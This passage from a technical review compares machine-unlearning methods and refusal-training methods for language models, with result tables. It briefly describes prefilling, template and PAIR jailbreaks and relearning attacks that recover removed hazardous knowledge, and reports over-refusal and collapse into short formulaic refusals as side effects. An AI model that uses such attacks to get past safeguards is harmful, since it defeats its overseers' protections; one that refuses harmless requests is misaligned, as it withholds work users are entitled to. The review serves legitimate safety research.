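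A language model's logits share weights, so the ratio could shift in either direction. When a retain set is available, Vasilev and colleagues add a second loss that keeps the student close to the frozen starting model on retained text. The second loss discourages general damage but has no direct effect on the ratio at positions in the forget set.

### UNDIAL in long runs

Dong and colleagues first tested UNDIAL on 15,000 passages that GPT-Neo models are known to have memorised. In the table, extraction measures how much of the memorised text the model still reproduces. MAUVE measures how closely the model's ordinary writing resembles human text (higher is better), and repetition is the share of three-token sequences that are repeated.

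| GPT-Neo 125M | Extraction | MAUVE | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.035 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.163 |
| Gradient ascent, 5 epochs | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.990 |
| NPO, 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 | 0.077 |
| NPO, 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.138 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.010 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.005 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 0.005 |

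NPO does about as well as UNDIAL after one epoch, but a second epoch ruins the model's writing. With UNDIAL, raising γ from 10 to 30 makes little difference, because the target for most memorised tokens is already close to zero at 10. UNDIAL still harms the writing, leaving MAUVE well below the original, though larger models lost less. At γ = 10, a 2.7-billion-parameter model's extraction score fell from 0.389 to 0.089, while its MAUVE score fell only from 0.800 to 0.774.

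Dong and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between Llama 2 7B, as it was trained, and the reference models of MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC News articles. Gradient ascent collapsed quickly. NPO barely changed at first, unlearned for a short while and then collapsed too, so the trainer would have to stop it at the right moment. UNDIAL's divergence levelled off at both learning rates (0.0001 and 0.00001) and at every γ from 2 to 16, although higher values of γ left the model further from the reference on retained articles. When removal requests arrived one after another, UNDIAL's utility stayed above 0.4, while that of the other methods fell close to zero.

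This is good evidence that a frozen target prevents runaway training, but levelling off does not guarantee a good model. Vasilev and colleagues also ran UNDIAL on MUSE, adding their loss on retained text. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the score on questions about retained articles fell from 55.0 to between 26 and 31. Dong and colleagues trained only a small adapter, which may have limited the damage in their runs, and they did not try recomputing the target.

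### Starting weights against current weights

Vasilev and colleagues compared the two sources of logits directly by training one version of Unilogit on MUSE with targets from the starting model and another with targets from the current weights. They tuned the first until both did equally well on retained articles. The version with current weights unlearned more of the forget set. The version with starting weights still beat UNDIAL, so part of Unilogit's advantage comes from the rule for computing the target rather than from recomputing it at each step.

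The comparison covers one dataset and one level of retained performance, and both versions used the frozen loss on retained text. The result favours using current weights for forgetting, but it provides little evidence about stability, because training on MUSE lasted only ten epochs and the comparison includes only finished models.

Vasilev and colleagues justify recomputing the target by assuming that each step of a good method moves the model closer to the retrained one, which would make each new target better than the last. They checked this on 100 samples from the forget set. Unilogit's targets got closer to the retrained model's output over the epochs, while UNDIAL's stayed where they were. The assumption held in that run, but if training moved the model in the wrong direction, the target would move that way too.

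Unilogit's gain over UNDIAL on MUSE is modest. On questions about the articles the models should have forgotten, Unilogit scored 54.3 and UNDIAL 58.3, with similar scores on retained articles (52.0 and 52.6). The starting model scored 63.3 on the questions about forgotten articles, and neither method came close to the goal of 33.9, the retrained model's score.

RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, provides no retain set, so it shows more clearly what a live target does without an anchor. Vasilev and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on it for three epochs. "Neighbours" are related facts that the model should keep.

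| Method | Learning rate | Forget set (lower is better) | Neighbours | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 68.4 | 77.5 | 43.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000002 | 39.3 | 74.0 | 43.0 |
| NPO | 0.000002 | 19.3 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| UNDIAL | 0.000005 | 56.9 | 73.2 | 41.9 |
| UNDIAL | 0.00001 | 57.2 | 65.5 | 41.0 |
| Unilogit | 0.0000002 | 20.4 | 65.7 | 41.9 |
| Unilogit | 0.0000005 | 5.8 | 43.2 | 28.1 |

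At the lower learning rate, Unilogit makes the model forget about as much as NPO does and preserves more neighbouring facts. Raising the rate 2.5-fold cuts the model's reasoning score by a third. With UNDIAL, the model loses little reasoning even at a rate 20 times higher than that, but forgetting also stops at about 57. The difference may come from γ as much as from the frozen weights, since a small γ leaves confident tokens nearly unchanged. Vasilev and colleagues note that gradient ascent comes close to Unilogit here. This fits the three-token example, in which the two methods follow the same path until Unilogit stops.

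The loss on retained text didn't always prevent damage either. Vasilev and colleagues also removed one seller's 387 listings from a model trained on e-commerce data. Both Unilogit runs they report erased the listings almost completely, but the score on neighbouring listings fell from 80.8 to 78.2 in one run and to 25.8 in the other. UNDIAL's best run left more of the seller's text in the model (a score of 15.1, compared with 89.3 before unlearning) and scored 75.9 on neighbouring listings.

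The best evidence that an unlearning target recomputed at each step can remain stable over a long run comes from image classifiers. Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, set the unwanted class to zero in the model's current prediction and rescale the other classes to make up the difference. Here too, once the model matches the target, recomputing it gives the same target. Their model quickly reached its final performance and kept it when training continued, while a model trained with reversed gradients got worse unless they stopped it in time. However, they trained on correctly labelled retained images every second epoch, which could have repaired any drift.

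### Removing only the surprising tokens

Unilogit and UNDIAL treat every token in the forget set as something to remove, including commas and words like "the". Dong and colleagues found that applying UNDIAL's loss only to nouns and names improved the balance between forgetting and writing quality. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) go further in *SHRED* and use the tokens not selected for removal to protect the model's other abilities.

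SHRED runs the starting model over each passage and ranks the positions by the probability the model gave to the actual next token. By default, it marks the lowest half for removal. These positions tend to hold names, dates and technical terms, while the upper half is mostly punctuation and common phrases. SHRED skips the opening of each passage, where probabilities are low only because the model has too little context.

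At the marked positions, the target gives the memorised token a probability of zero and rescales the rest. In the three-token example, the target is (0, 0.80, 0.20). At the other positions, the target is the starting model's distribution, so the student is trained to keep predicting ordinary language as before. This replaces a retain set. A stronger variant also removes the most likely alternatives at each marked position, in case a paraphrase would reveal the same fact.

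The teacher is frozen, so the trainer can compute its targets in advance. But the published loss, as written, could not start training, because it compares teacher and student only on tokens that the target keeps, and the student already matches the teacher exactly on those tokens at the first step. The working code presumably includes the removed token in the comparison.

Hu and colleagues tested how long training could run on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. After SHRED converged, its utility score changed by at most 0.02 over tens of thousands of further steps. When they marked every position for removal, which they describe as essentially UNDIAL, utility changed more and the balance between forgetting and utility was worse. Since the teacher was frozen in both cases, the difference comes from the unmarked positions.

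TOFU's utility score combines knowledge of retained fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. SHRED lowered the probability of correct answers about the retained authors from 0.99 to 0.74, but raised it from 0.07 to 0.25 for real authors and from 0.02 to 0.11 for general facts. Hu and colleagues interpret the gains as recovery of knowledge that the original training on fictitious authors had crowded out. That may be right, but a user who needed information about the retained authors would still notice the loss. On MUSE's news articles, knowledge of the retained set fell from 0.552 to 0.389, while the retrained model scored 0.550. The unmarked tokens seem to protect general language better than they protect related facts.

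SHRED also stayed fairly stable over three successive removal requests on TOFU, losing 0.08 in utility while NPO lost about 0.15. It was much less effective on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge useful for building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Accuracy on the cyberattack questions fell by only about 3 to 5 percentage points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the documents in the forget set and the questions. SHRED can remove a fact only if the fact appears in the text it is given, so it suits leaked personal data better than a whole field of dangerous knowledge.

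### Relearning and the partly reset copy

A model can stop producing the unwanted text and still keep most of the knowledge it needs to produce it. Hu and colleagues tested this by training each unlearned model for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 questions it should have forgotten. The average probability of correct answers rose by 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations. It rose by only 0.05 for a model that had never seen the questions, so SHRED leaves some recoverable knowledge.

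Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model trained to match even a perfect target can retain hidden knowledge. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and an "oracle" model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the first model to match the oracle's predictions on both languages until the distillation loss was close to zero. When they trained the two on Korean afterwards, the matched model learned it much faster than the oracle. A student with random starting weights, taught by the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both students had the same teacher, so the hidden knowledge must have come from the matched model's starting weights.

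An oracle is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had been through ordinary unlearning. The unlearned model, now frozen, taught a student with random weights, and removal again became much harder to reverse. Training a student from scratch is expensive, however. Their cheaper method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

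Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. The damaged copy (the student) then learns from the intact unlearned model (the teacher), using forward KL on general training text, until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material or completes one pass through the training data. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α = 0, and from random weights when α and β are both 1.

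The removal largely survived further training in two small-scale tests, one on Korean and one on multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues trained the finished models on the removed material for up to 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, and reported the result from the rate that recovered the most. UNDO balanced retained ability and resistance to relearning better than UNDIAL and the other methods they compared. At its strongest setting, it was as resistant as a model retrained on filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation that retraining needed.

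The student's results still depend on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU had already lowered the teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, and distilling that teacher into a fresh student gave weaker results than distilling a better teacher.

On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model with knowledge relevant to weapons, UNDO slowed relearning on WMDP but no longer had a clear lead. At α = 0.25, accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 0.55 to 0.49. At α = 0.6, the setting from the small-scale comparison, it fell to 0.25, the level of guessing among four answers. Lee and colleagues blame too little repair training, since they were limited to 300 million tokens, while Gemma's developers originally used 2 trillion.

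## Refusal training with outside answers, self-written answers and a frozen self-teacher

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model responds to requests for it. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often need another round of refusal training because learning to reason weakens their earlier refusals. This extra round can reduce their reasoning ability, a loss known as the safety tax.

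In May 2026, Fu and colleagues compared three sources for the training target, all using the same pool of 40,000 prompts. SafeChain uses answers from a larger outside model. In ThinkSafe, the starting model writes the answers in advance. In OPSA, their own method, a frozen copy of the model scores answers the student has just written.

### Answers from a 70B outside model

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, answer each of 50,000 harmful and harmless prompts five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five answers safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left about 40,000 prompt-answer pairs.

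The choice of outside model strongly affects both safety and coding ability. When Jiang and colleagues trained a 7B model on these answers, its share of safe responses to StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 36.4% to 53.4%. Its coding score on LiveCodeBench stayed at about 39%. Training on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts raised the safe share to 95.2% but cut the coding score to 14.5%. GPT-3.5's answers contain no chain of thought, which may be why the coding score fell so far.

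The 70B model is not very safe either, since 44.7% of its own answers to StrongReject were harmful. This may explain why SafeChain made one model, Qwen3-8B, less safe in Fu and colleagues' comparison. Its average rate of harmful answers over three test sets rose from 27.33% to 34.00%, and its rate on StrongReject rose from 5.30% to 19.60%. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger rise on StrongReject, from 4.47% to 38.95%, which is close to the 70B model's own rate. The student seems to have picked up the 70B model's tendency to comply with harmful requests, even though every answer in the data had passed the filter.

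The filter keeps few of the prompts on which a model most needs help. A prompt that the outside model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five checks, while one it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. Lee and colleagues applied the same filter to answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself, without any refusal instruction. After training on those answers, the model's average over the harmful sets and an over-refusal test went from 19.6% to 21.3%. The filter can therefore explain why training didn't help, but probably not the much larger rise with SafeChain.

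### Refusals the model writes for itself

ThinkSafe's refusal instruction lets more of the model's own answers pass the filter. Lee and colleagues argue that such answers also make a better target because they are closer to what the model would write anyway. Let p be the starting model's distribution over whole answers, a the share of those answers that the filter accepts, and p⁺ the same distribution restricted to accepted answers. For any target r that contains only accepted answers,

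KL(r‖p) = −ln a + KL(r‖p⁺)

Every safe target has a penalty of at least −ln a. The second term adds to this penalty unless the target is the model's own filtered distribution.

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a brief refusal 8% of the time, a refusal with an explanation 2% of the time, and harmful advice otherwise. Keeping only the refusals gives a target distribution of 80% brief refusals and 20% explained ones, whose KL divergence from the model's original distribution is ln 10, or about 2.30. If an outside model instead supplies a target of 20% brief refusals and 80% explained ones, the divergence is 3.13. A refusal instruction can also shift the balance between safe answers, so ThinkSafe's own targets for harmful prompts may diverge somewhat more than the filtered distribution does.

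The formula measures distance from the starting model, which is a poor guide to quality, since the explained refusals may be better. But the distance can matter a great deal in practice. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and the similarly sized R1-Distill-1.5B on each other's refusals, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 percentage points of reasoning accuracy.

### OPSA's loss and the teacher flip rate

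OPSA adds up the divergence between teacher and student at every position t of the answer y that the student writes to prompt q. The loss is

Σ_harmful Σₜ D(p₀(· | c_h, q, y₍<t₎), p_θ(· | q, y₍<t₎)) + Σ_harmless Σₜ D(p₀(· | c_b, q, y₍<t₎), p_θ(· | q, y₍<t₎))

where p₀ is the frozen copy, p_θ the student, y₍<t₎ the answer before position t, and D the equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. The context c_h allows only a brief refusal and forbids even a safer or educational version of the answer. The context c_b describes the request as safe and forbids refusing it.

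The teacher can correct the student only if the context c_h changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the frozen teacher answers unsafely without the context and safely with it. If the teacher answers 80 of 100 harmful requests unsafely without the context, and the context makes 60 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 60%. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate contexts and chose the one with the highest flip rate.

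They then trained three small models with a weak, a medium and a strong context, using only 96 harmful prompts and various numbers of harmless ones. Each cell gives the results for the three contexts in that order.

| Model | Flip rate | Harmful answers after training (HarmBench) | Harmless prompts refused after training (WildBenign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0%, 71.3%, 77.5% | 73.0%, 11.4%, 5.1% | 0.3%, 24.8%, 23.5% |
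| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0%, 58.0%, 66.3% | 41.9%, 15.9%, 9.3% | 0.0%, 8.8%, 19.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9.0%, 35.0%, 54.3% | 75.8%, 40.1%, 34.7% | 4.1%, 16.6%, 16.5% |

In every model, a higher flip rate was associated with fewer harmful answers, but three contexts are too few to establish a general rule. Fu and colleagues also report no corresponding increase in over-refusal, but their appendix shows that all three models refused far more harmless prompts with the strong context than with the weak one.

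This over-refusal occurs even with a frozen teacher, so feedback through the teacher's weights can't have caused it. The teacher never receives c_h with a harmless prompt either. The student gets no context and has to learn which prompts call for a refusal, and a stronger context makes its mistakes worse. The flip rate can't detect this problem because it is measured only on the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

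### Results on five models

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained all the weights of five models for three epochs. The first table gives the average rate of harmful answers on three test sets, then the average over-refusal rate on two.

| Model | Start | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.90%, 1.70% | 46.71%, 2.45% | 19.02%, 14.76% | 15.42%, 6.41% |
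| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.17%, 0.20% | 40.53%, 1.26% | 13.84%, 4.61% | 3.92%, 11.86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.33%, 0.80% | 34.00%, 0.78% | 1.12%, 8.13% | 1.92%, 6.17% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.30%, 0.65% | 51.05%, 2.58% | 42.02%, 13.89% | 32.33%, 6.30% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.83%, 0.30% | 34.41%, 1.13% | 10.02%, 7.97% | 8.76%, 4.05% |

The second gives the composite safety score, which combines all five rates, and the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and code. Higher is better for both.

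| Model | Safety: ThinkSafe | Safety: OPSA | Reasoning: start | Reasoning: SafeChain | Reasoning: ThinkSafe | Reasoning: OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 82.69 | 88.18 | 51.72 | 39.05 | 44.32 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.85 | 92.90 | 71.42 | 66.31 | 67.78 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.08 | 96.38 | 84.04 | 84.26 | 83.31 | 86.58 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 69.23 | 78.08 | 61.23 | 59.80 | 57.61 | 60.94 |
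| R1-Distill-8B | 90.80 | 93.12 | 73.00 | 69.52 | 71.06 | 71.76 |

OPSA beat ThinkSafe on both scores for every model, by an average of 4.00 points on safety and 3.04 on reasoning. The safety gains were largest on the smallest models. On Qwen3-8B the gain was only 0.30 points, and OPSA gave harmful answers slightly more often but refused fewer harmless requests. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA refused far more harmless requests than ThinkSafe (11.86% against 4.61%).

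More than half of the reasoning gain comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. OPSA leads by an average of 8.66 points on HumanEval and 1.62 points on the other four tests. Fu and colleagues also used a single training seed and chose each model's checkpoint using the same safety tests they report, so small differences mean little.

OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe held when the amount and mix of training data changed. On the two smallest models, OPSA scored higher on composite safety at every training-set size from 10% to 100% of the prompts. It also did better in 46 of 48 comparisons that varied the number of harmful prompts and the ratio of harmless to harmful ones.

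### Jailbreaks

The next table gives attack success rates for three kinds of jailbreak, with ThinkSafe first and OPSA second. In a prefilling attack, the attacker begins the model's chain of thought with text agreeing to help. Human templates are jailbreak prompts written by people. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a request repeatedly based on the target model's replies.

| Model | Prefilling | Human templates | PAIR |
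|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7%, 2.3% | 12.8%, 9.9% | 25.8%, 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 12.6% | 22.0%, 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2%, 0.0% | 1.4%, 0.7% | 8.6%, 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 14.3%, 3.6% | 26.1%, 31.5% | 34.8%, 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 8.2%, 0.4% | 10.8%, 20.9% | 18.0%, 20.5% |

OPSA's clearest gain is against prefilling, where on-policy training should help because the student is trained to recover from its own bad starts. PAIR, which changes the request instead of the start of the answer, succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

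### Four differences between ThinkSafe and OPSA

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's lead to on-policy training, but the two methods differ in more than their samples.

| | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used in training | Stored answers from the starting model | Fresh answers from the student |
| Loss | Raise the probability of each stored token | Match the teacher's full distribution |
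| Teacher's context for harmless prompts | None | Instruction to help and not refuse |
| Filtering | Only answers that Llama Guard accepts | None |

Any of these could affect the results. The instruction to help, for example, would probably reduce over-refusal directly. The choice of divergence also matters. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with forward KL alone, harmful answers fell from 15.42% to 11.83% and over-refusal rose from 6.41% to 10.25%.

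They also found that ThinkSafe's student stays further from the safety-prompted teacher than OPSA's does, especially in the first ten tokens, which mostly determine whether the response helps or refuses. But OPSA trains its student to reduce this distance, so the smaller distance isn't evidence that fresh samples cause its better behaviour.

Lee and colleagues ran a closer comparison on Qwen3-0.6B. In their on-policy version, a frozen teacher receives ThinkSafe's refusal instruction for harmful prompts and no instruction for harmless ones. They also tried a ThinkSafe variant that keeps the stored answers but, on harmless prompts, trains the student to match the frozen model's full distribution. The table also includes a model trained by reinforcement learning on a safety classifier's scores. The safety figure averages three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

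| Training | Safety average | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.65% | 43.97% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe, full distribution on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| Frozen teacher, fresh samples | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |

With the same refusal instruction, on-policy training improved safety by less than one point. It improved reasoning by 1.7 points, but matching the full distribution on stored harmless answers achieved almost the same gain in a tenth of the time, so much of the benefit in this experiment came from using the full distribution as the target. The experiment covers only one small model and doesn't test matching the teacher's full distribution on stored answers to harmful prompts. Comparing that method with OPSA under the same contexts would isolate the effect of fresh samples.

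SafeChain and ThinkSafe differ in more than who wrote the answers. ThinkSafe also adds a refusal instruction and drops the rule that all five answers must be safe. The exchange of refusals between Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B is better evidence about the effect of the answers' source, because both models wrote their answers under a refusal instruction.

*EOPSA*, from September 2026, includes a second group's comparison of ThinkSafe and OPSA, using the published code for both. The comparison measures the share of harmful requests handled safely, the over-refusal rate and average reasoning. EOPSA is a modified form of on-policy self-distillation.

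| Model | Start | ThinkSafe | OPSA | EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.41, 0.20, 62.79 | 79.46, 2.62, 60.25 | 88.71, 10.60, 59.94 | 91.15, 6.20, 61.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.37, 1.20, 74.65 | 93.04, 2.80, 74.08 | 96.67, 6.40, 73.55 | 98.08, 6.22, 74.29 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.17, 1.40, 66.66 | 70.39, 4.20, 64.75 | 93.43, 12.60, 65.67 | 96.14, 14.60, 66.71 |

OPSA again made the models safer than ThinkSafe did. However, all three models refused more harmless requests with OPSA than with ThinkSafe, and two scored slightly lower on reasoning. The tests and models differ from those Fu and colleagues used, but the lower average over-refusal they found doesn't look like a reliable benefit of OPSA.

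### Teacher signals that fail late or change only the style

*EOPSA* tries to fix two problems with the frozen teacher's corrections. One is that they become unreliable late in an answer that began badly. To measure this, *EOPSA* has the student write the first part of an answer and the teacher, with its safety context, write the rest. The share of these combined answers that a classifier judges safe, called the teacher rescue rate, falls steeply as the student's part gets longer.

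EOPSA therefore limits the length of the student's answers during training. Every 50 steps, it measures the rescue rate after 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and chooses the longest of these at which the rate is at least 75%. In the run described, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens at step 50 because the student's openings had become safer.

Very short answers are not ideal either. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B with fixed length limits, safety was 80.30% at 32 tokens, 85.06% at 512 and 82.83% at 1,024. The adaptive limit reached 86.11%, only about one point above the best fixed limit, but it removed the need to find that limit by trial and error.

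The other problem is that the safety context changes the teacher's style as well as its decisions. About 8% of tokens account for 80% of the total KL divergence, and *EOPSA* classifies 71% of these high-divergence tokens as irrelevant to safety. In some, the teacher prefers "handle" to "approach". In others, teacher and student predict the same word with different confidence. Training on every token teaches the student these differences too.

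EOPSA keeps a position only if the most likely next words of the student and teacher suggest a change in the decision. For example, the student's most likely word might be "Then" while the teacher's is "But", or the teacher might introduce a word such as "illegal". A language model compiles the lists of these words before training. The filter discards 98.5% of positions, leaving about seven per answer. *EOPSA* introduces the general method with reverse KL but uses forward KL to train on the remaining positions.

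| Qwen3-1.7B | Safety | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 83.48% | 6.80% | 60.49% |
| Adaptive length only | 86.11% | 6.80% | 60.49% |
| Token filter only | 89.20% | 7.40% | 61.18% |
| Both | 91.15% | 6.20% | 61.73% |

The token filter improves safety beyond the effect of the length limit, and the choice of tokens matters. With answers limited to 128 tokens, training on a random 2% of positions gave 80.36% safety, training on the 2% with the highest divergence gave 85.27%, and using the filter gave 90.02%.

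But the discarded tokens still carry some information about safety. Training only on positions where both copies predicted the same word raised safety from 54.41% to 79.27%, and training only on function words such as "the" and "of" raised it to 75.63%. The filter seems to select the tokens that carry more information about safety, rather than separate safety from style.

The filter may also let the student become more cautious than its teacher. It keeps positions where the teacher moves towards refusal and the student doesn't, but usually discards the reverse, so an overly cautious student gets little correction. *EOPSA* reports that its students became safer than the frozen teacher and attributes this to learning the decision to refuse without the teacher's hesitations, which could be true as well. On R1-Distill-7B, over-refusal reached 14.60%, higher than with ThinkSafe or OPSA.

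### One test of a refreshed teacher

Fu and colleagues kept OPSA's teacher frozen and left using a moving average of the student as the teacher for future work. *EOPSA*'s main method also uses a frozen teacher, but the paper's appendix includes a run on Qwen3-1.7B in which the trainer copied the student's weights into the teacher every 100 steps. This run used neither the length limit nor the token filter.

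| Teacher | Safety | Mathematics | Science | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Average reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 83.48% | 89.93% | 36.36% | 84.55% | 31.12% | 60.49% |
| Refreshed every 100 steps | 91.61% | 86.80% | 32.83% | 76.22% | 25.90% | 55.44% |

The starting model averaged 62.79% on the reasoning tests, so refreshing the teacher increased the drop from 2.3 points to 7.35. If the run lasted 200 steps like the others, only one refresh, at step 100, could have affected it.

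The teacher's context stayed the same, so this is a fairly direct test of feedback through the weights. As in the earlier log-odds example, a refresh applies the safety context to a model that is already more cautious, and any damage to the student's reasoning also enters the new target.

Learning to be safer probably doesn't by itself explain why the refreshed model lost reasoning, because EOPSA reached almost the same safety with a frozen teacher and kept its reasoning at 61.73%. But EOPSA trained on fewer tokens, so the fairest comparison would be a frozen teacher with a stronger context and the same full-token loss. The refresh test also doesn't measure over-refusal, the side effect that repeated safety instructions seem most likely to cause.

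### Training from a written policy

In OPSA, the teacher's context is a few sentences instructing it to refuse. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a full written policy instead, such as rules based on the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, so that a model can be trained on a new policy before anybody has written example answers for it. A later section covers a similar method in which a constitution in the teacher's prompt led to collapse into short refusals.

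PolicyAlign first has a strong language model, such as GPT-5.4, write requests that would violate the policy. It then selects the requests on which the policy changes the model's behaviour most. The student answers each request without the policy and the teacher answers it with the policy. The score is

s = average log-probability of the student's answer − average log-probability of the teacher's answer

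with both averages taken per token under the student. If they are −0.3 and −1.5, the score is 1.2, which means that the student strongly prefers its own answer. OPSA's flip rate selects a context for a given set of requests, whereas this score selects requests for a given policy. Unlike the flip rate, it doesn't check whether the teacher's answer is actually safe.

On Qwen2.5-7B, selecting requests by this score instead of at random raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 74.1% to 87.6% on WildJailbreak and from 72.0% to 84.2% on Fortress, a set of attacks related to national security. The share of harmless requests it answered hardly changed.

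The student then trains on its own answers with reverse KL. In the experiments, the teacher is an EMA of the student's weights with a decay of 0.99, although it appears in the equations as a reference model. General safety training lasts 50 steps, after which the starting weights still make up about 61% of the teacher. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where ability is the average score on knowledge, science and mathematics tests.

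| Model | Harmful requests and attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.52% | 94.4% | 43.79% |
| Start, with the policy in its prompt | 19.29% | 85.2% | 44.86% |
| Fine-tuned on safe answers from the outside model | 8.03% | 81.6% | 38.04% |
| PolicyAlign | 6.95% | 88.8% | 44.58% |

PolicyAlign matches training on outside answers in safety and does much less damage, the same advantage that ThinkSafe and OPSA have over SafeChain on most models. Its student is also safer and answers more harmless requests than the starting model with the policy in its prompt, which is essentially the teacher at the first step. The pattern was the same on three other models. This could be partly because the teacher changes during training, but EOPSA's students also became safer than their frozen teacher.

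According to the method description, all the training requests are harmful, so there are no harmless prompts to act as an anchor, and a moving teacher could take on any extra caution the model learns. Over-refusal rose, with the model answering 5.6 percentage points fewer harmless requests than before, but there was no collapse. In finance, where training lasted 100 steps and the starting weights' share in the teacher fell to 37%, the model still answered 99.32% of harmless requests, compared with 99.94% at the start. Wu and colleagues did not test a frozen teacher or train for longer, so their results show that a slowly moving teacher can work for 50 to 100 steps, but not whether it works better than a frozen one.

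## How a safety constitution in the teacher's prompt produced short refusals

PolicyAlign's students stayed helpful, but a similar experiment on a model that reads images produced less helpful answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B towards a copy of itself that had a written safety constitution in its prompt. The student became much safer, but its answers also became shorter and more alike.

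### The constitution and the training prompts

Under the constitution, the model should silently work out what harm the request and image could lead to, then choose one of three responses. If the request is dangerous, the model should refuse, explain the risk and suggest a harmless alternative. If the request is harmless but the image shows some other hazard, it should warn the user and give safe guidance. Otherwise it should answer fully and directly. The constitution includes no instruction to keep answers short. OPSA's context for harmful requests is much stricter and allows only a brief refusal, yet OPSA reports gains with a frozen safety-prompted teacher.

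The training data consists of 5,000 safety prompts, 3,000 general ones and 300 harmless requests that look risky. The student answers without seeing the constitution, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at every position. Training lasts three epochs.

### Safer answers that lose comparisons

Wen and colleagues tried this method and several variants. One puts a reference answer in the teacher's prompt instead of the constitution. Another adds forward KL at positions where the teacher's entropy is high. In a third, an outside reward model scores the whole answer, and the teacher only affects how much credit or blame each token gets. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers and reinforces the better ones, uses the reward model without a teacher.

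In the table, VLSBench measures how often the model responds safely to risky combinations of text and image. The win rates come from BeaverTails-V, where language models compare each answer with the starting model's, so the starting model scores 50. SIUO effectiveness measures whether an answer is useful.

| Training | VLSBench safety | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | SIUO effectiveness |
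|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.63 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 85.62 |
| Constitution | 99.46 | 64.52 | 25.00 | 90.41 |
| Reference answer | 85.19 | 44.66 | 14.40 | 89.82 |
| Constitution, added forward KL | 68.50 | 50.76 | 45.86 | 94.61 |
| Outside reward, teacher assigns credit | 99.69 | 66.89 | 21.01 | 88.02 |
| Outside reward only (GRPO) | 100.00 | 63.84 | 50.70 | 85.63 |

The VLSBench score is not very informative by itself, because its judge counts both refusals and warnings as safe, so a model that refused everything could score 100. But the student trained with the constitution did not refuse everything. Its SIUO effectiveness rose, and on VLGuard, another image safety test, its compliance score for safe requests rose from 94.98 to 96.59. Its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell only from 74.80 to 71.10. The student's answers had become much less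 expressive. Judges found most of them acceptable individually but usually preferred the starting model's in side-by-side comparisons.

### Length, variety and word overlap

Wen and colleagues found that the collapsed variants gave much shorter and much less varied answers to 50 sampled questions. They also used a language model to sort the answers by how much they explained, which showed a shift from reasoned explanations towards short, formulaic replies.

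One question was whether a sticker with an anarchy symbol, shown in a picture, could promote drug abuse. The starting model answered no and explained what the symbol means. The trained model's response began like a refusal, "No, I can't help with that", but then answered the question by stating that the symbol had nothing to do with drugs.

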